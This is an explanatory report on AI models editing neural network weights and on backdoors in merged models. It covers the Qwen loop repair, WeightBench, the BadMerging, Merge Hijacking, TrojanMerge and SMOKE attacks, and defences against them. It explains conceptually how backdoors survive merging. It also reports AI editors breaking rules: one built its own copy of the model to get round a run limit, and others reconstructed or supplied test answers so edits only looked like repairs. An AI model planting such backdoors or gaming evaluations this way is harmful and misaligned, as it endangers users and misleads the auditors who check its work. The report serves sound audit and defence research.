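Astra worked from raw numbers alone only on networks of 172,000 weights or fewer. In every experiment on a language model, it wrote Python programs to analyse the weights, as a human engineer would. Honnibal fairly objects that the post's summary doesn't clearly distinguish these two methods. It begins with what Astra can do "just by looking at the raw weights" and then introduces the Qwen result with "likewise".

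### Networks written as programs

Astra received the rules and source code of a simplified version of Breakout, a game in which the player moves a paddle to keep a ball bouncing against a wall of bricks. It wrote a complete network for the game in one reply, without running anything. The network averaged 517 points, while a network of the same design scored 25 after 500 million steps of PPO, a standard method of learning by trial and error. That baseline was probably weak. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) cites a tuned version of PPO that scored 679 elsewhere, although the scoring rules may differ.

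Only 815 of the Breakout network's 20,486 weights are non-zero, and it uses 6 of the 32 units in its first layer. Those six compute where the ball will land relative to the paddle, and the second layer moves the paddle there. The weights into the second layer are in the hundreds, so its units act like switches. For example, if the ball will land one column to the right of the paddle, a tanh unit with a weight of 500 outputs tanh(500), which is 1 to hundreds of decimal places. With a weight of 0.08, the median in a PPO-trained network, the unit would output about 0.08, and the decision would depend on how that small number combines with many others.

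Goworek and colleagues, at the Alan Turing Institute in London, repeated the experiment three times, and Astra's networks scored 514, 550 and 307. To test whether Astra was reproducing a network from its training data, they also asked it for networks to play mirror-image and upside-down versions of Breakout, neither of which exists anywhere else. Astra's standard network scored 0.5 and 0.0 on these versions, while the networks it wrote for them averaged 515. On Seaquest, another of the three games, Astra's networks averaged 26, about half the score in the MIT post, which suggests that the result of a single run is a poor guide to the next.

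The Turing researchers think that Astra designs a strategy as a program and then translates it into weights. Part of their evidence is a comparison with an earlier model. Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, wrote a Python program that scored 580 at Breakout, but the networks it wrote scored only about 31. Astra, from September, writes networks that score half to two-thirds as much as its programs. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, reached a similar view after repeating the MIT study with Claude Opus 5.5 on other networks. Claude repaired a controller for driving a car up a hill, raising its success rate from 0% to 100%, and wrote several controllers from scratch. All of them implement textbook solutions.

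Handwritten digits are harder to reduce to rules. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write the weights of a network that classifies them, without showing it any images, and its three attempts averaged 50% accuracy. A few lines of code that compare each image with the average picture of each digit get 82%, and ordinary training gets 97%. But 50% is five times chance, so Astra can turn a vague idea of what a digit looks like into weights that partly work. It did equally well on digits rotated by a quarter turn, which is further evidence against memorisation.

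If a network is a compiled program, someone should be able to recover the program. Goworek and colleagues gave the Breakout network and the game's rules and code to Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 in separate sessions. They asked each model to write an equivalent Python program. The models could analyse the weights with Python but were not allowed to run the network or simulate the game. Both finished within about six minutes. Each program chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested, and each averaged 502.9 points over 1,000 games, the same as the network. Both models also found that the network ignores the bricks.

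The method also worked on bad networks. The same two models decompiled three more Breakout networks, one written by Claude Opus 5.5 and two by earlier language models. These networks scored 336, 14 and 1, and the resulting programs matched them in every state tested, including their mistakes. This matters for an audit because a decompiler that silently corrected mistakes would hide what the auditor is looking for. However, the researchers enforced the ban on running the network only by telling the models not to, and relied on another agent to confirm that they had complied. All the decompiled networks were written by language models and had about 20,000 weights. Nearly all the weights in a trained network have small values, which is a reason not to expect the same result there.

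### How Astra stopped Qwen's loops

Qwen3.5-0.8B is a small language model that reasons in writing before it answers, and it often gets stuck repeating the same few lines. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, 93% of its answers reached the 32,768-token limit. The researchers mentioned looping as a possible problem in their prompt but left Astra to find the remedy. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructed what Astra did from the released logs.

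Astra first wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive piece of reasoning and a looping version of it. It ran Qwen on all eight and recorded the residual stream at one layer. The residual stream is a list of 1,024 numbers that the model keeps for each token, and every layer adds its output to it. Astra averaged the lists for the looping texts, subtracted the average for the productive ones and scaled the result to length 1. The resulting vector $u$ is the direction in which the stream shifts when Qwen loops.

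Astra then changed two layers, 15 and 19, to push against that direction. The output of an MLP is a sum of the columns $w_j$ of its last matrix, each multiplied by an activation $h_j$:

$$Wh = \sum_j h_j\,w_j$$

The number $u\cdot w_j$ measures how strongly column $j$ pushes the model towards looping. Astra subtracted a multiple of that push:

$$w_j \;\to\; w_j - \alpha\,(u\cdot w_j)\,u$$

In an example with vectors of two numbers instead of 1,024, $u=(0.6,\,0.8)$ and $w_j=(2,\,1)$, so $u\cdot w_j = 2$. Setting $\alpha=1$ gives the new column $(0.8,\,-0.6)$, which has no component along $u$. Setting $\alpha=6$ gives $(-5.2,\,-8.6)$, whose component along $u$ is −10, so the column now pushes away from looping five times as hard as it originally pushed towards it.

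Astra chose $\alpha$ and the columns by testing edits on practice problems. The unedited model solved about 9% of them. Changing every column in both layers raised this to 33% with $\alpha=1$ and 48% with $\alpha=3$, while using a random direction gave 12.5%. The final edit used $\alpha=6$ on the 64 columns in each layer that pushed hardest towards looping, and the edited model solved 55%. This edit changes 2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model.

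Qwen's score on MATH-500 rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and the share of its answers that hit the token limit fell from 93% to 33%. Qwen also loops on tasks outside mathematics, so its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, rose too, from 21% to 62%.

### Replies to the Qwen edit

All the changed columns in a layer moved along the same vector $u$, so the edit to each matrix has the form $uv^\top$, as in ROME. At every token, the edit adds $(v\cdot h)\,u$ to the residual stream. In *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, Zhi Wang, Brandon Hsu and colleagues at UC San Diego (2026) identify this as a special case of activation steering, in which an engineer adds a chosen direction to a model's activations while it runs. They improved on Astra's edit by training the part that sets how much of $u$ is added. They also found that Astra's short invented texts gave a much more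 effective direction than Qwen's real output did.

A company could steer a model through the software that runs it and change its behaviour as much as if it had edited the weights. The weight file would stay the same, so an identity check based on its hash would still pass. A customer who wants to confirm that the model behaves as declared also needs a record of the running software.

An attacker can plant a backdoor with the same kind of low-rank edit that Astra used for a repair. *Scalpel and Brush* cites SteerEdit, which writes a steering direction into an MLP's last matrix so that it acts only when a trigger appears in the input.

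Barry's reply concerns the search. Once $u$ is known, choosing the best $v$ is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that ordinary software solves. The program looks for the smallest total change that satisfies two conditions on the activations $h_t$ at each token:

$$\min_v \sum_j |v_j| \quad\text{with}\quad v\cdot h_t \le -\delta \ \text{ on looping tokens},\qquad |v\cdot h_t| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ on productive tokens}$$

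The first condition requires a push of at least $\delta$ against looping, and the second allows almost no push elsewhere. In practice no $v$ satisfies every condition, so the solver adds a penalty for each violation. Minimising the sum of absolute values tends to set most entries to zero, which selects the columns automatically. Two runs of about a minute each replaced roughly eight hours of Astra's trial and error. The resulting edit changed 16,291 weights, and the edited model scored 51.7% on MATH-500, compared with 50.9% for Astra's edit in the same test. Barry also found the direction with a simple repetition detector and no language model, and that edit still scored 47.8%.

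Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, argues that a competent human researcher would have taken the same steps. Barry's result supports this for the Qwen edit. This helps auditors, because a repair that follows a known method is easier to recognise and check than one that only its maker could have devised.

Takehi and colleagues accept that the edit removed an obstacle and added no mathematical ability. They tried the same thing on Gemma 3 270M, a model that rarely loops, and its score rose from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, adds that Astra was run once for each budget of forward passes and that the results did not rise steadily with the budget. With 25 passes, the edited Qwen scored only 14.1%.

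Other editors stopped the looping by changing different parts of the model. Kundu gave Claude the task, and it raised Qwen's score from 6.7% to between 51.4% and 58.1% without changing the loop direction. It rescaled the model's final layer, which makes the choice of each next word more random, and altered the scores of the word "Wait" and of the marker that ends the reasoning. The rescaling accounted for about a third of the gain and has much the same effect as an ordinary sampling setting. According to *A Bias in Disguise* (2026), an editor in *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (2026) gained 29.45 points by changing 1,023 weights. A vendor could therefore stop a model from looping with many different edits, and a customer can't determine from a good test score which one the vendor made.

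The score also doesn't prove that the editor understood the model. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that search may find an edit that improves a benchmark without such understanding. Astra's work on Qwen involved some understanding and some search. The random-direction control is evidence that $u$ matters, but Astra chose the strength and the columns by trial and error.

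### WeightBench

A benchmark gives a broader picture than a few successes. Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, set 42 tasks on networks of 2,000 to 7 billion weights, and limited how often the editing models could run them. The software keeps a tamper-evident log and computes each score from it:

$$S = G\; e^{-2.23D}\,(1-0.1\,u)\,(1-0.1\,c)$$

$G$ is the share of the possible improvement that the editor achieved, $D$ is the damage to the network's other abilities, and $u$ and $c$ are the shares of the edit and computing budgets it used. An edit that achieves half the possible improvement, does damage of 0.1 and uses up both budgets scores 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.32.

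| Track | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek v4-flash | GPT-6.1-sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading weights | 0.671 | 0.656 | 0.744 | 0.470 | 0.928 |
| Repairing networks | 0.300 | 0.381 | 0.404 | 0.187 | 0.571 |
| Recognising impossible edits | 0.491 | 0.500 | 0.492 | 0.181 | 0.260 |
| Writing networks | 0.369 | 0.569 | 0.829 | 0.000 | 0.863 |
| Compressing without data | 0.177 | 0.225 | 0.207 | 0.238 | 0.220 |

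GPT-6.1-sol skipped four of the repair tasks, so its 0.571 is not directly comparable with the other scores in that row. All the figures are lower bounds, because an automatic audit flagged 39 of the 312 runs as suspicious, and each flagged run counts as zero until a person has reviewed it.

The best models write small networks well but are poor at repairing language models under these rules. They do much better with more freedom. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) gave four editing models 16 examples of a simple task, such as finding antonyms, and let them run a small language model up to 50 times. Astra's edits brought the small model to 92.6% on average, compared with 87.9% for an adapter trained on the same examples.

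In the track on impossible edits, the editor had to separate skills something was blocking, as looping blocked Qwen's mathematics, from skills the network had never learned. The three Claude models scored between 0.485 and 0.500 on every task, no better than guessing. An editor that cannot tell the difference may accept a request it should refuse and deliver something that only looks like a repair. Skianis and Likas saw this happen when they stated a task and showed the editor the test questions without answers. The editor supplied the answers from its own knowledge, and the edited model got all of those questions right. For antonyms, capital cities and translation, however, the edit had only stored the individual answers, and the edited model scored between 0% and 17% on new questions. The insurer should therefore test the correction to its dates on examples the vendor has never seen.

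Language models may evaluate their weight edits more accurately when they can test them. Zhang, Wang and Lin (2026), in *Can LLMs Debug Robots by Editing Their Weights?*, let Astra test its edits to robot-control models in a simulator. In 13 sessions on problems such as changed camera views, it withdrew 12 of its edits and kept one, which brought no significant gain.

### Reading an edit back

An auditor who has both the original and the edited model can subtract one from the other to see which weights changed. For Astra's Qwen edit, the difference in each of the two matrices has rank one, so the auditor can use standard linear algebra to recover $u$ and $v$ up to a scaling factor. This shows which direction the edit adds to the residual stream and which activations control it.

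But the other 99.98% of Qwen's weights are still unreadable, and they determine how that direction affects the model's answers. They could also contain a backdoor that was there before Astra started. The insurer can't even isolate the edit in its file without a copy of the merged weights from just before the vendor made the edit.

Even an isolated edit may be hard to interpret. Skianis and Likas examined 87 finished edits to one small model. In 32 of them, the editor had written simple MLP units. Each unit has a detector $k$ that recognises the prompt's format, and it adds a vector $v$ that makes the model perform the task. If $x$ is the model's internal state, the unit adds all of $v$ when $k\cdot x$ is about 1 and roughly $(k\cdot x)^2\,v$ when $k\cdot x$ is small, so a weak match of 0.1 adds only about a hundredth of $v$. Another 17 edits kept the existing detectors and changed only what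 the units add, and the remaining 38 changed other parts of the model.

The researchers then applied only the readable part of each edit. This kept at least 90% of the accuracy in 37 of 47 cases, including 28 where the readable part was the whole edit. In five cases, the edit contained a readable unit but other changes produced the effect, so an auditor who examined only that unit would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

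The number of weights an edit changed was a useful warning sign of harm. None of the 44 edits to fewer than 100,000 weights noticeably harmed the model's general handling of text, while 5 of the 14 edits to more than 10 million weights did.

These edits also behave a little like unintended backdoors. The detector responds to the format of the prompt, so the new skill appears only when the prompt has the expected wording. With one editor's edits, accuracy fell to 13% when the prompt used a question-and-answer wording. When the researchers told an editor that they would test four wordings, average accuracy across the four rose from 32% to 78%, but the edits grew to about 8.7 million weights.

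An auditor can prove the limits of some edits. In three other sessions, Zhang, Wang and Lin had Astra repair a robot model that could turn on a stove but misinterpreted unusual names for it. In the session that helped most, Astra changed 65 rows in the table that converts each token into numbers, moving them towards the rows of words that the robot already handled. When an instruction contains none of those 65 tokens, the model never reads the changed rows, so it must compute exactly the same action as before. In the tests, success on instructions with an edited token rose from 74.3% to 87.5%, and none of the 430 other outcomes changed. An auditor can establish this guarantee without understanding the model's remaining 3.6 billion weights, but it doesn't cover new uses of the edited words or faults that were already there.

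### What the released logs let an outsider verify

Takehi and colleagues released complete logs of every experiment they reported. According to Maier, the logs contain the prompts, Astra's replies with summaries of its reasoning, the code it ran, the output it received, the networks and the evaluations. All 1,125 of Astra's turns were audited to confirm that it used only the allowed tools. The edited Qwen is available as an exact list of its differences from the original.

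An outsider can therefore check the identity of the weights and much of the process that produced them. Zhang, Wang and Lin rebuilt the edited Qwen, confirmed that the hashes matched for both the original and the edited matrices, and measured 49.4% on MATH-500, close to the reported 48.1%. An engineer at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models, also rebuilt it from the logs and repeated the evaluation. Neither needed Astra, because its decisions ended up as ordinary code that makes the same edit whenever it is run on the same weights.

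Astra's decisions are much harder to repeat because it is a proprietary model that may change, and another session may lead to a different edit. The logs record what it did, but its full reasoning is hidden and only summaries are available. Identifying the editor gets more complicated when a model edits itself, as in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), because each edit also changes the editor. A useful record would include a hash of the weights before and after every edit.

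Researchers can also use detailed logs to detect broken rules. Skianis and Likas meant to limit each editor to 50 runs of the small model, but they found from their records that Gemini 4 Argon had built its own copy of the model's computation and tested edits on that. Another editor, an open-weight model, had read the task files and reconstructed the test questions, so the researchers set its run aside. They also found that about half of the editing runs had used examples typed in from the editor's own knowledge, in some cases covering up to 98% of the hidden test questions. A vendor who declared only the 16 supplied examples would have left out much of the data used to make the edit.

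A vendor can run several editing sessions and publish an accurate log of only the one it liked, just as it can choose among a generator's outputs. Kundu limited such selection by writing down the grading rules and the number of attempts before each experiment and reporting every attempt.

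## Merged models and the backdoors they can inherit

Before the language model edited the insurer's weights, the vendor had merged the hypernetwork's adapter with a stranger's adapter from a public repository. Merging is popular because it needs no training and often no data. In *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) count more than 160 merged descendants of the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A merged model may inherit a backdoor from any of its parents.

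### Task arithmetic

Most merging methods build on task arithmetic, which Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues introduced in 2022. It starts with a base model, whose weights are $W_0$, and several models that people have fine-tuned from it. The task vector $t_i$ of model $i$ is the list of changes that fine-tuning made to the weights, and the merge adds a portion of each task vector to the base model:

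$$t_i = W_i - W_0, \qquad W = W_0 + \sum_i \lambda_i\, t_i$$

The coefficient $\lambda_i$ sets how much of each model's changes the merge keeps. Suppose one weight is 1.0 in the base model, 1.4 in a version fine-tuned for French and 0.8 in a version fine-tuned for law. The task vectors contain +0.4 and −0.2 for that weight, so with both coefficients at 0.5 the merged weight is 1.1. An adapter is already a task vector, so the vendor was also doing task arithmetic when it summed two adapters with coefficients $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$.

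The simplest variant, which suits models trained for the same task, averages $n$ models by setting every coefficient to $1/n$. For models trained on different tasks, *BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) reports that a common choice is 0.3 for each. In the paper's tests, CLIP, a model that matches images with text, averaged 59.1% accuracy on six image-recognition tasks before fine-tuning, and a merge of six fine-tuned versions averaged 76.5%.

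Other variants make the task vectors sparse so that they interfere less with each other. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two widely used ones, TIES and DARE. TIES discards the smallest changes in each task vector, picks the dominant sign for each weight, and averages only the changes that have that sign. If three models change a weight by +0.4, +0.2 and −0.3, a plain average gives +0.1 and TIES gives +0.3. DARE deletes a random share of the changes and scales up the rest to compensate, doubling them if it deleted half.

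A merged model has several parents and no training run of its own. Each parent was trained separately, often by people who had no contact with each other, and no loss function scored the combined weights during that training. An auditor needs to know what data the base model and every parent were trained on, as well as the merging method, the coefficients and, for DARE, the random seed. Some methods also use data during the merge, such as AdaMerging, which uses unlabelled examples to choose a separate coefficient for every layer. Anyone who has all of this can repeat the merge, but inferring the parents from the finished file is much harder.

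### Why ordinary backdoors fade

Merging weakens a backdoor along with everything else in a task vector. Suppose a model gives the attacker's answer whenever a certain internal number rises above 2, and one parent adds 6 to that number when the input contains the trigger. Used alone, this parent has a coefficient of 1, so the number reaches 6 and the backdoor works. With a coefficient of 0.5, the backdoor adds 3, which is still enough, but with 0.3 it adds only 1.8, and the merged model behaves normally even when the trigger is present.

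The example assumes that halving a change to the weights halves its effect. That is not true of neural networks in general, but it is roughly true of models fine-tuned from the same base. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Feature Space*, rely on this property. If $f(W)$ is a model's internal activation for some input, and a merge takes a share $s$ of one model and $1-s$ of another, then

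$$f\big(sW_1 + (1-s)W_2\big) \approx s\,f(W_1) + (1-s)\,f(W_2)$$

with an error of at most $\frac{1}{2}s(1-s)\,H\,\|W_1-W_2\|^2$, where $H$ is a limit on how sharply $f$ curves between the two models. Doubling the distance between the models quadruples this limit on the error, so the example is a better guide for lightly fine-tuned parents than for heavily altered ones.

Experiments show that merging can weaken a backdoor. Zhang and colleagues put BadNets, a backdoor attack from 2017, into one CLIP model, which then gave the attacker's answer for 100% of images containing a small patch. After they combined it with five clean models using task arithmetic, the merged model did so for 5%. They tried four older attacks with five merging methods, and none succeeded on more than 29% of images. In 2024 Ansh Arora and colleagues proposed merging as a way to clean backdoored language models.

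### Backdoors that survive a merge

In the toy example, an attacker could keep the backdoor working by making the 6 larger or by choosing a trigger that already pushes the base model partway to 2. If the trigger adds 1.5 in the base model, a coefficient of 0.3 brings the total to 1.5 + 0.3 × 6 = 3.3, which is above 2 again.

*BadMerging* used the second approach. Its trigger is a patch covering about 1% of the image, which the researchers tuned to mislead the original CLIP model. They then trained one parent to respond to that patch. After that parent was merged with five clean ones, the attack succeeded on 97% to nearly 100% of images under all five merging methods. The attack needed both the tuned patch and the special training. When the backdoored parent was a classifier of everyday objects, the tuned patch alone worked on 11% to 52% of images, and the special training without the tuned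 patch on at most 22%. The merged model's accuracy on normal images was 76.4%, compared with 76.5% for a clean merge, so ordinary benchmarks would not have raised suspicion.

The attack could also affect tasks handled by another party's model. In one test, the attacker contributed a classifier of everyday objects and another party contributed one for traffic signs. The merged model misclassified 93% to 99% of traffic signs with the patch as stop signs. The attacker had only five pictures of the target class and did not know which other models would be merged. A buyer who tested the attacker's model only on its advertised task would have missed the attack.

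*BadMerging* dealt with image classifiers. *Merge Hijacking* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) extended the threat to three language models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-7B. The trigger was a rare word, which made the backdoored model output a fixed word instead of an answer. The attack took the first route, amplifying the backdoor's part of the weights. In the toy example, doubling the 6 to 12 would give 3.6 at a coefficient of 0.3.

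Merge Hijacking succeeded more than 90% of the time on all three models with task arithmetic, DARE and two other sparsifying methods of merging. On Llama-3-8B, the success rate of BadNets fell from 100% before merging to 0% afterwards, while that of Merge Hijacking stayed between 92% and 100%. Merge Hijacking worked on most inputs even when the malicious parent had a weight of 0.2 in a merge of three models, and its success rate reached 100% in merges of up to six.

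The amplification made the merged Llama model less accurate. On a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, it scored 74.4%, compared with 77.8% for a clean merge. Stronger amplification lowered accuracy further, which limits how much dilution an attacker can offset. The main tests were fairly easy for the attacker, since they used short classification tasks and a single fixed output. None of the parents came from a hypernetwork, whose adapters can be many times larger than fine-tuned ones and might dilute a backdoor differently.

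### The argument that the shared base model is to blame

In *Backdoor Vectors*, Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) trained two models for the same task, one with a backdoor and one without, and subtracted the clean model's weights from the backdoored model's. The result, a backdoor vector, isolates what the attack changed. Adding it to a clean model installs the backdoor, and subtracting it from a backdoored model weakens the backdoor.

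These vectors were similar across attacks. For backdoors made with BadMerging, which tunes its patch to the base model, the average cosine similarity between two vectors was 0.60 to 0.72, depending on the dataset. For BadNets, which uses a fixed patch, it was 0.39 to 0.47. Pawlak and colleagues conclude that the core weakness is that the base model is openly available. Everyone who contributes to a merge needs the base model's weights, so an attacker can search those weights for inputs that already mislead the model. Every parent and the merged model inherit most of the base model, including its vulnerability to these inputs.

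Their best evidence comes from merges in which every parent was clean. Patches tuned to the base model misled these merges, especially when the parents had learned different tasks. Fixed patches had no effect. An auditor could therefore confirm that no fine-tuning run was tampered with and still receive a model that an outsider can exploit, because the flaw was already in the base model.

This does not explain the whole problem, because several triggers that nobody had tuned to the base model also succeed. Pawlak and colleagues combined several fixed-patch backdoors into one that worked on 100% of images in merges of six models, while the uncombined version had worked on 2% or less. The rare word used as a trigger in *Merge Hijacking* was not tuned to the base model either. Tuning also does not guarantee success. In a larger version of CLIP, the tuned patch worked on fewer than 0.3% of images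 after a merge of ten models for the same task.

The argument therefore explains BadMerging well but does not hold for every attack. Each of these attackers started by fine-tuning an open base model, but so does every honest contributor, and a company that withheld its base model would stop all outsiders from making models to merge. The strength of the backdoor relative to its model's merging coefficient matters at least as much as whether the attacker could inspect the base model.

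### Safe parents and an unsafe merge

In the attacks described so far, the malicious parent contains a working backdoor, which a sufficiently good test could find before the merge. Li and colleagues removed that opportunity with TrojanMerge, an attack that changes two parents so that each still refuses most harmful requests but the merged model does not. The attack has no trigger, so the merged model is unsafe for everyone who uses it.

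Merging two safe models can produce an unsafe one, even if their activations just average. Suppose a model answers harmful requests only when two internal numbers are both above 1. One parent has the values (3, 0) and the other has (0, 3), so both are safe. The merged model has their average, (1.5, 1.5), so it answers harmful requests.

Li and colleagues tested pairs of models from three families on 520 harmful requests. The table gives the percentage that each model answered.

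| Family | Original parents | Merge of the originals | Altered parents | Merge of the altered parents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 3.1 and 8.1 | 1.9 | 26.3 and 29.0 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3 | 1.0 and 1.9 | 3.1 | 23.3 and 3.1 | 81.0 |
| Mistral | 25.0 and 21.9 | 24.0 | 23.1 and 26.2 | 85.4 |

The merges in the table used task arithmetic. TIES, DARE and a fourth method gave averages between 74% and 79%, so the effect is not limited to task arithmetic.

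Three of the six altered parents were clearly less safe than the originals, although Li and colleagues describe the altered parents as about as safe. Anyone who compared those three with the originals would have noticed the difference. All six also lost between 5 and 16 percentage points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The Mistral pair best supports the description, because both altered parents stayed within 5 points of the originals on safety, but their MMLU scores fell the most.

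The attack also depends on how the victim merges the models. Where the researchers did not fix the merging settings, they searched for the most harmful ones. When they scaled the combined task vectors by 0.4 instead of 1, the Llama 3 merge answered about 20% of the harmful requests. When one Mistral parent had 90% of the weight, the rate fell to 46.9%. Uneven weights also defeat the attack in the small example, where 0.9 and 0.1 give (2.7, 0.3), which is safe. For the attack to work, a victim would have to choose both of the attacker's models and combine them in fairly equal proportions.

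Chen and colleagues showed in October 2026 that one malicious parent is enough to give a merged model a backdoor. Their attack, SMOKE, produces a language model that refuses harmful requests with or without a trigger phrase. Once someone merges this model with one or two clean models that the attacker has never seen, the merged model complies when the trigger phrase is present. The researchers tested the attack on versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen with 8 or 9 billion weights, using three merging methods (task arithmetic, TIES and DARE). The malicious model complied with none of the 120 test requests before merging, while the merged models complied with 86% to 96% of them when the trigger was present.

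In the paper's theory, the safe models form a region in the space of all possible weights. If a merge can move the weights by at most a distance $\rho$, a model that becomes unsafe through merging must start within $\rho$ of the region's edge. This is close to a restatement of the problem. The important finding comes from the experiments, which show that an attacker can place a model near the edge without knowing what the victim will merge it with. The attack left a trace in Llama, whose merged versions complied with 8% to 18% of harmful requests even without the trigger, compared with 2.5% for clean merges.

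A merged model can therefore be dangerous even if the hashes of all its parents match, the list of parents is complete and every parent passes its safety tests. A test of the merged model covers only the coefficients used in that merge, so if the insurer's vendor later raises $\lambda_2$ to make the model more polite, the vendor has to test it again.

### Defences for merged models

A defender usually has little information. *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace* (2024) assumes that the defender has the parents' files but doesn't know whether any of them contains a backdoor, or in which weights. The defences in the following table work under roughly these conditions. The first four rows come from Yuan and colleagues and give averages over three text tasks. The fifth comes from Pawlak and colleagues, and the last two from Zhu and colleagues.

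| Defence | Attack | Attack success | Accuracy on normal inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing each input | Merge Hijacking | 100% to 41% | 81% to 80% |
| CleanGen | Merge Hijacking | 100% to 0% | 81% to 60% |
| CleanGen | Merge Hijacking with wrong labels as the output | 96% to 71% | 81% to 66% |
| Fine-pruning | Merge Hijacking | 100% to 100% | 81% to 81% |
| Subtracting a backdoor vector | BadMerging, ten models for one task | 84% to 67% | 86% to 86% |
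| Subtracting a backdoor vector | BadMerging, six models for different tasks | 98% to 64% | 64% to 43% |
| LFPM | BadMerging, six models for different tasks | 98% to 0.5% | 64% to 59% |

Paraphrasing has another language model reword each input, which often removes a trigger word. It requires an extra model call for every request, and the attack still succeeds about 40% of the time. CleanGen compares the merged model's output with that of a second model and replaces suspicious words. It stopped the backdoor completely when the attacker's output was an odd fixed word, but it also replaced many correct answers. When the attacker's output was a plausible wrong label, most attacks succeeded. Fine-pruning trains the merged model further on a few hundred clean examples and then removes some of its weights. It had no effect on the backdoor.

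The subtraction defence, which Pawlak and colleagues call a simple baseline, uses the similarity between backdoor vectors. The defender makes a backdoor with a plain white square as the trigger, computes its vector and subtracts a portion of it from the merge. This requires no knowledge of the real attack. On one dataset, it reduced BadMerging's success rate from 84% to 67% with almost no loss of accuracy. Against the stronger backdoors that Pawlak and colleagues made by combining several, it only reduced the success rate on the same dataset from 99.99% to 99.83%.

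The test by Zhu and colleagues was harsher, and the defence reduced the merged model's accuracy by about a third. This may be partly because the tasks were different. A vector that contains little that is useful for one task can overlap with weights that another task needs. Zhu and colleagues attribute the loss to the difficulty of separating the two kinds of weights.

The paper's own defence, LFPM, trains an additional model to resist inputs that imitate a backdoor's effects, then blends it into the merge. It was much more effective, and kept the attack's success rate at 2.4% even when the attacker knew how it worked. Accuracy fell unevenly across the six tasks, which the average doesn't show. It dropped from 62% to 46% on satellite images and from 43% to 33% on traffic signs, while three of the other four tasks lost almost nothing. The defender also needs a set of clean images, 10,000 in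 this experiment. The tests covered only image classifiers. Because LFPM adds another trained model to the merge, a provenance record should list that model as another parent.

Defences have been tested less against parents that are safe on their own but dangerous when merged. Li and colleagues tried a method by Hammoud and colleagues that uses safety data to choose the merging coefficients. Given the two altered parents, the method put nearly all the weight on one. Li and colleagues count this as a failure because the user doesn't get a useful merge. The lopsided weighting could also serve as a warning, since it in effect kept the two dangerous parents from being combined.

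Someone who still has the parent models can also rebuild the merge, leaving out one parent at a time, to see whether a harmful behaviour disappears. This needs no training, but it only helps once somebody has seen the behaviour.

Chen and colleagues obtained a more encouraging result with BEAT, a detector designed to distinguish requests that contain a trigger from those that do not. It scored between 50% and 57% on the malicious parents and between 94% and 100% on the merged models. A score of 50% is equivalent to guessing, and 100% is perfect. However, BEAT examines requests as they arrive, so it can catch an attacker using the backdoor but cannot clear a merged model before its release.

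## Backdoors that inspecting the weights cannot reveal

The insurer would rather find a backdoor by examining the weights before it uses the model, and some scanners find ordinary backdoors this way. But for a few kinds of network, cryptographers have proved that an attacker can plant a backdoor that no practical examination of the weights would reveal, even with methods that nobody has invented yet.

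### Backdoors written directly into the weights

An attacker can plant a backdoor without poisoned data by directly changing a trained network's weights. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022) did this to image classifiers in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. Trained classifiers contain many neurons that have little influence on the answer. The attack makes some of these neurons respond strongly to the trigger and push the classifier toward the answer the attacker wants. The attacker needs the weights and a few sample images, but not the training data.

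In tests on four tasks (recognising handwritten digits, house numbers, everyday objects and the faces of public figures) and four network designs, the backdoor worked on at least 96% of images containing the trigger, and accuracy on normal images fell by no more than about 3%. Because the attacker chooses every change, the altered weights can stay within the usual range, and later fine-tuning may barely change them. The attack happens after training ends, so the training records may still be complete and accurate.

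Hong and colleagues argue that no complete defence is possible, because an attacker who knows a defence can adjust the weights to evade it. Their prediction is plausible, but defenders can adapt too. Settling the question requires a theorem, which needs an exact definition of "undetectable".

### Three meanings of "undetectable"

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, gave the first formal definitions. They compare two training procedures. The honest one produces a model $h$, and the dishonest one produces a model $\tilde h$ together with a secret key that activates its backdoor. An auditor receives one model and has to decide which procedure made it. The auditor's advantage is

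$$\big|\Pr[\text{auditor flags } \tilde h] - \Pr[\text{auditor flags } h]\big|$$

An advantage of 0 is no better than guessing, and an advantage of 1 means that the auditor is always right.

A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient auditor who can only send inputs and read outputs gains a meaningful advantage in telling the backdoored model from a clean one. "Efficient" means the auditor's computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. Computational white-box undetectability is the same guarantee against efficient auditors who can see every weight. Statistical white-box undetectability extends that guarantee to auditors with unlimited computing power.

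The statistical version uses the total variation distance between the two distributions of models:

$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\int |p(x)-q(x)|\,dx$$

This distance equals the largest advantage any auditor can have. Suppose one weight is always 0 or 1, with a 50% chance of being 1 after honest training and a 55% chance after dishonest training. The distance is then 0.05. If both kinds of model are equally common, even the best auditor identifies the training procedure correctly only 52.5% of the time.

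All three definitions concern a model that honest training could have produced. An attacker whose backdoor meets them still can't hide changes to a published model, because anyone with the original can compare the hashes.

### Signatures and random features

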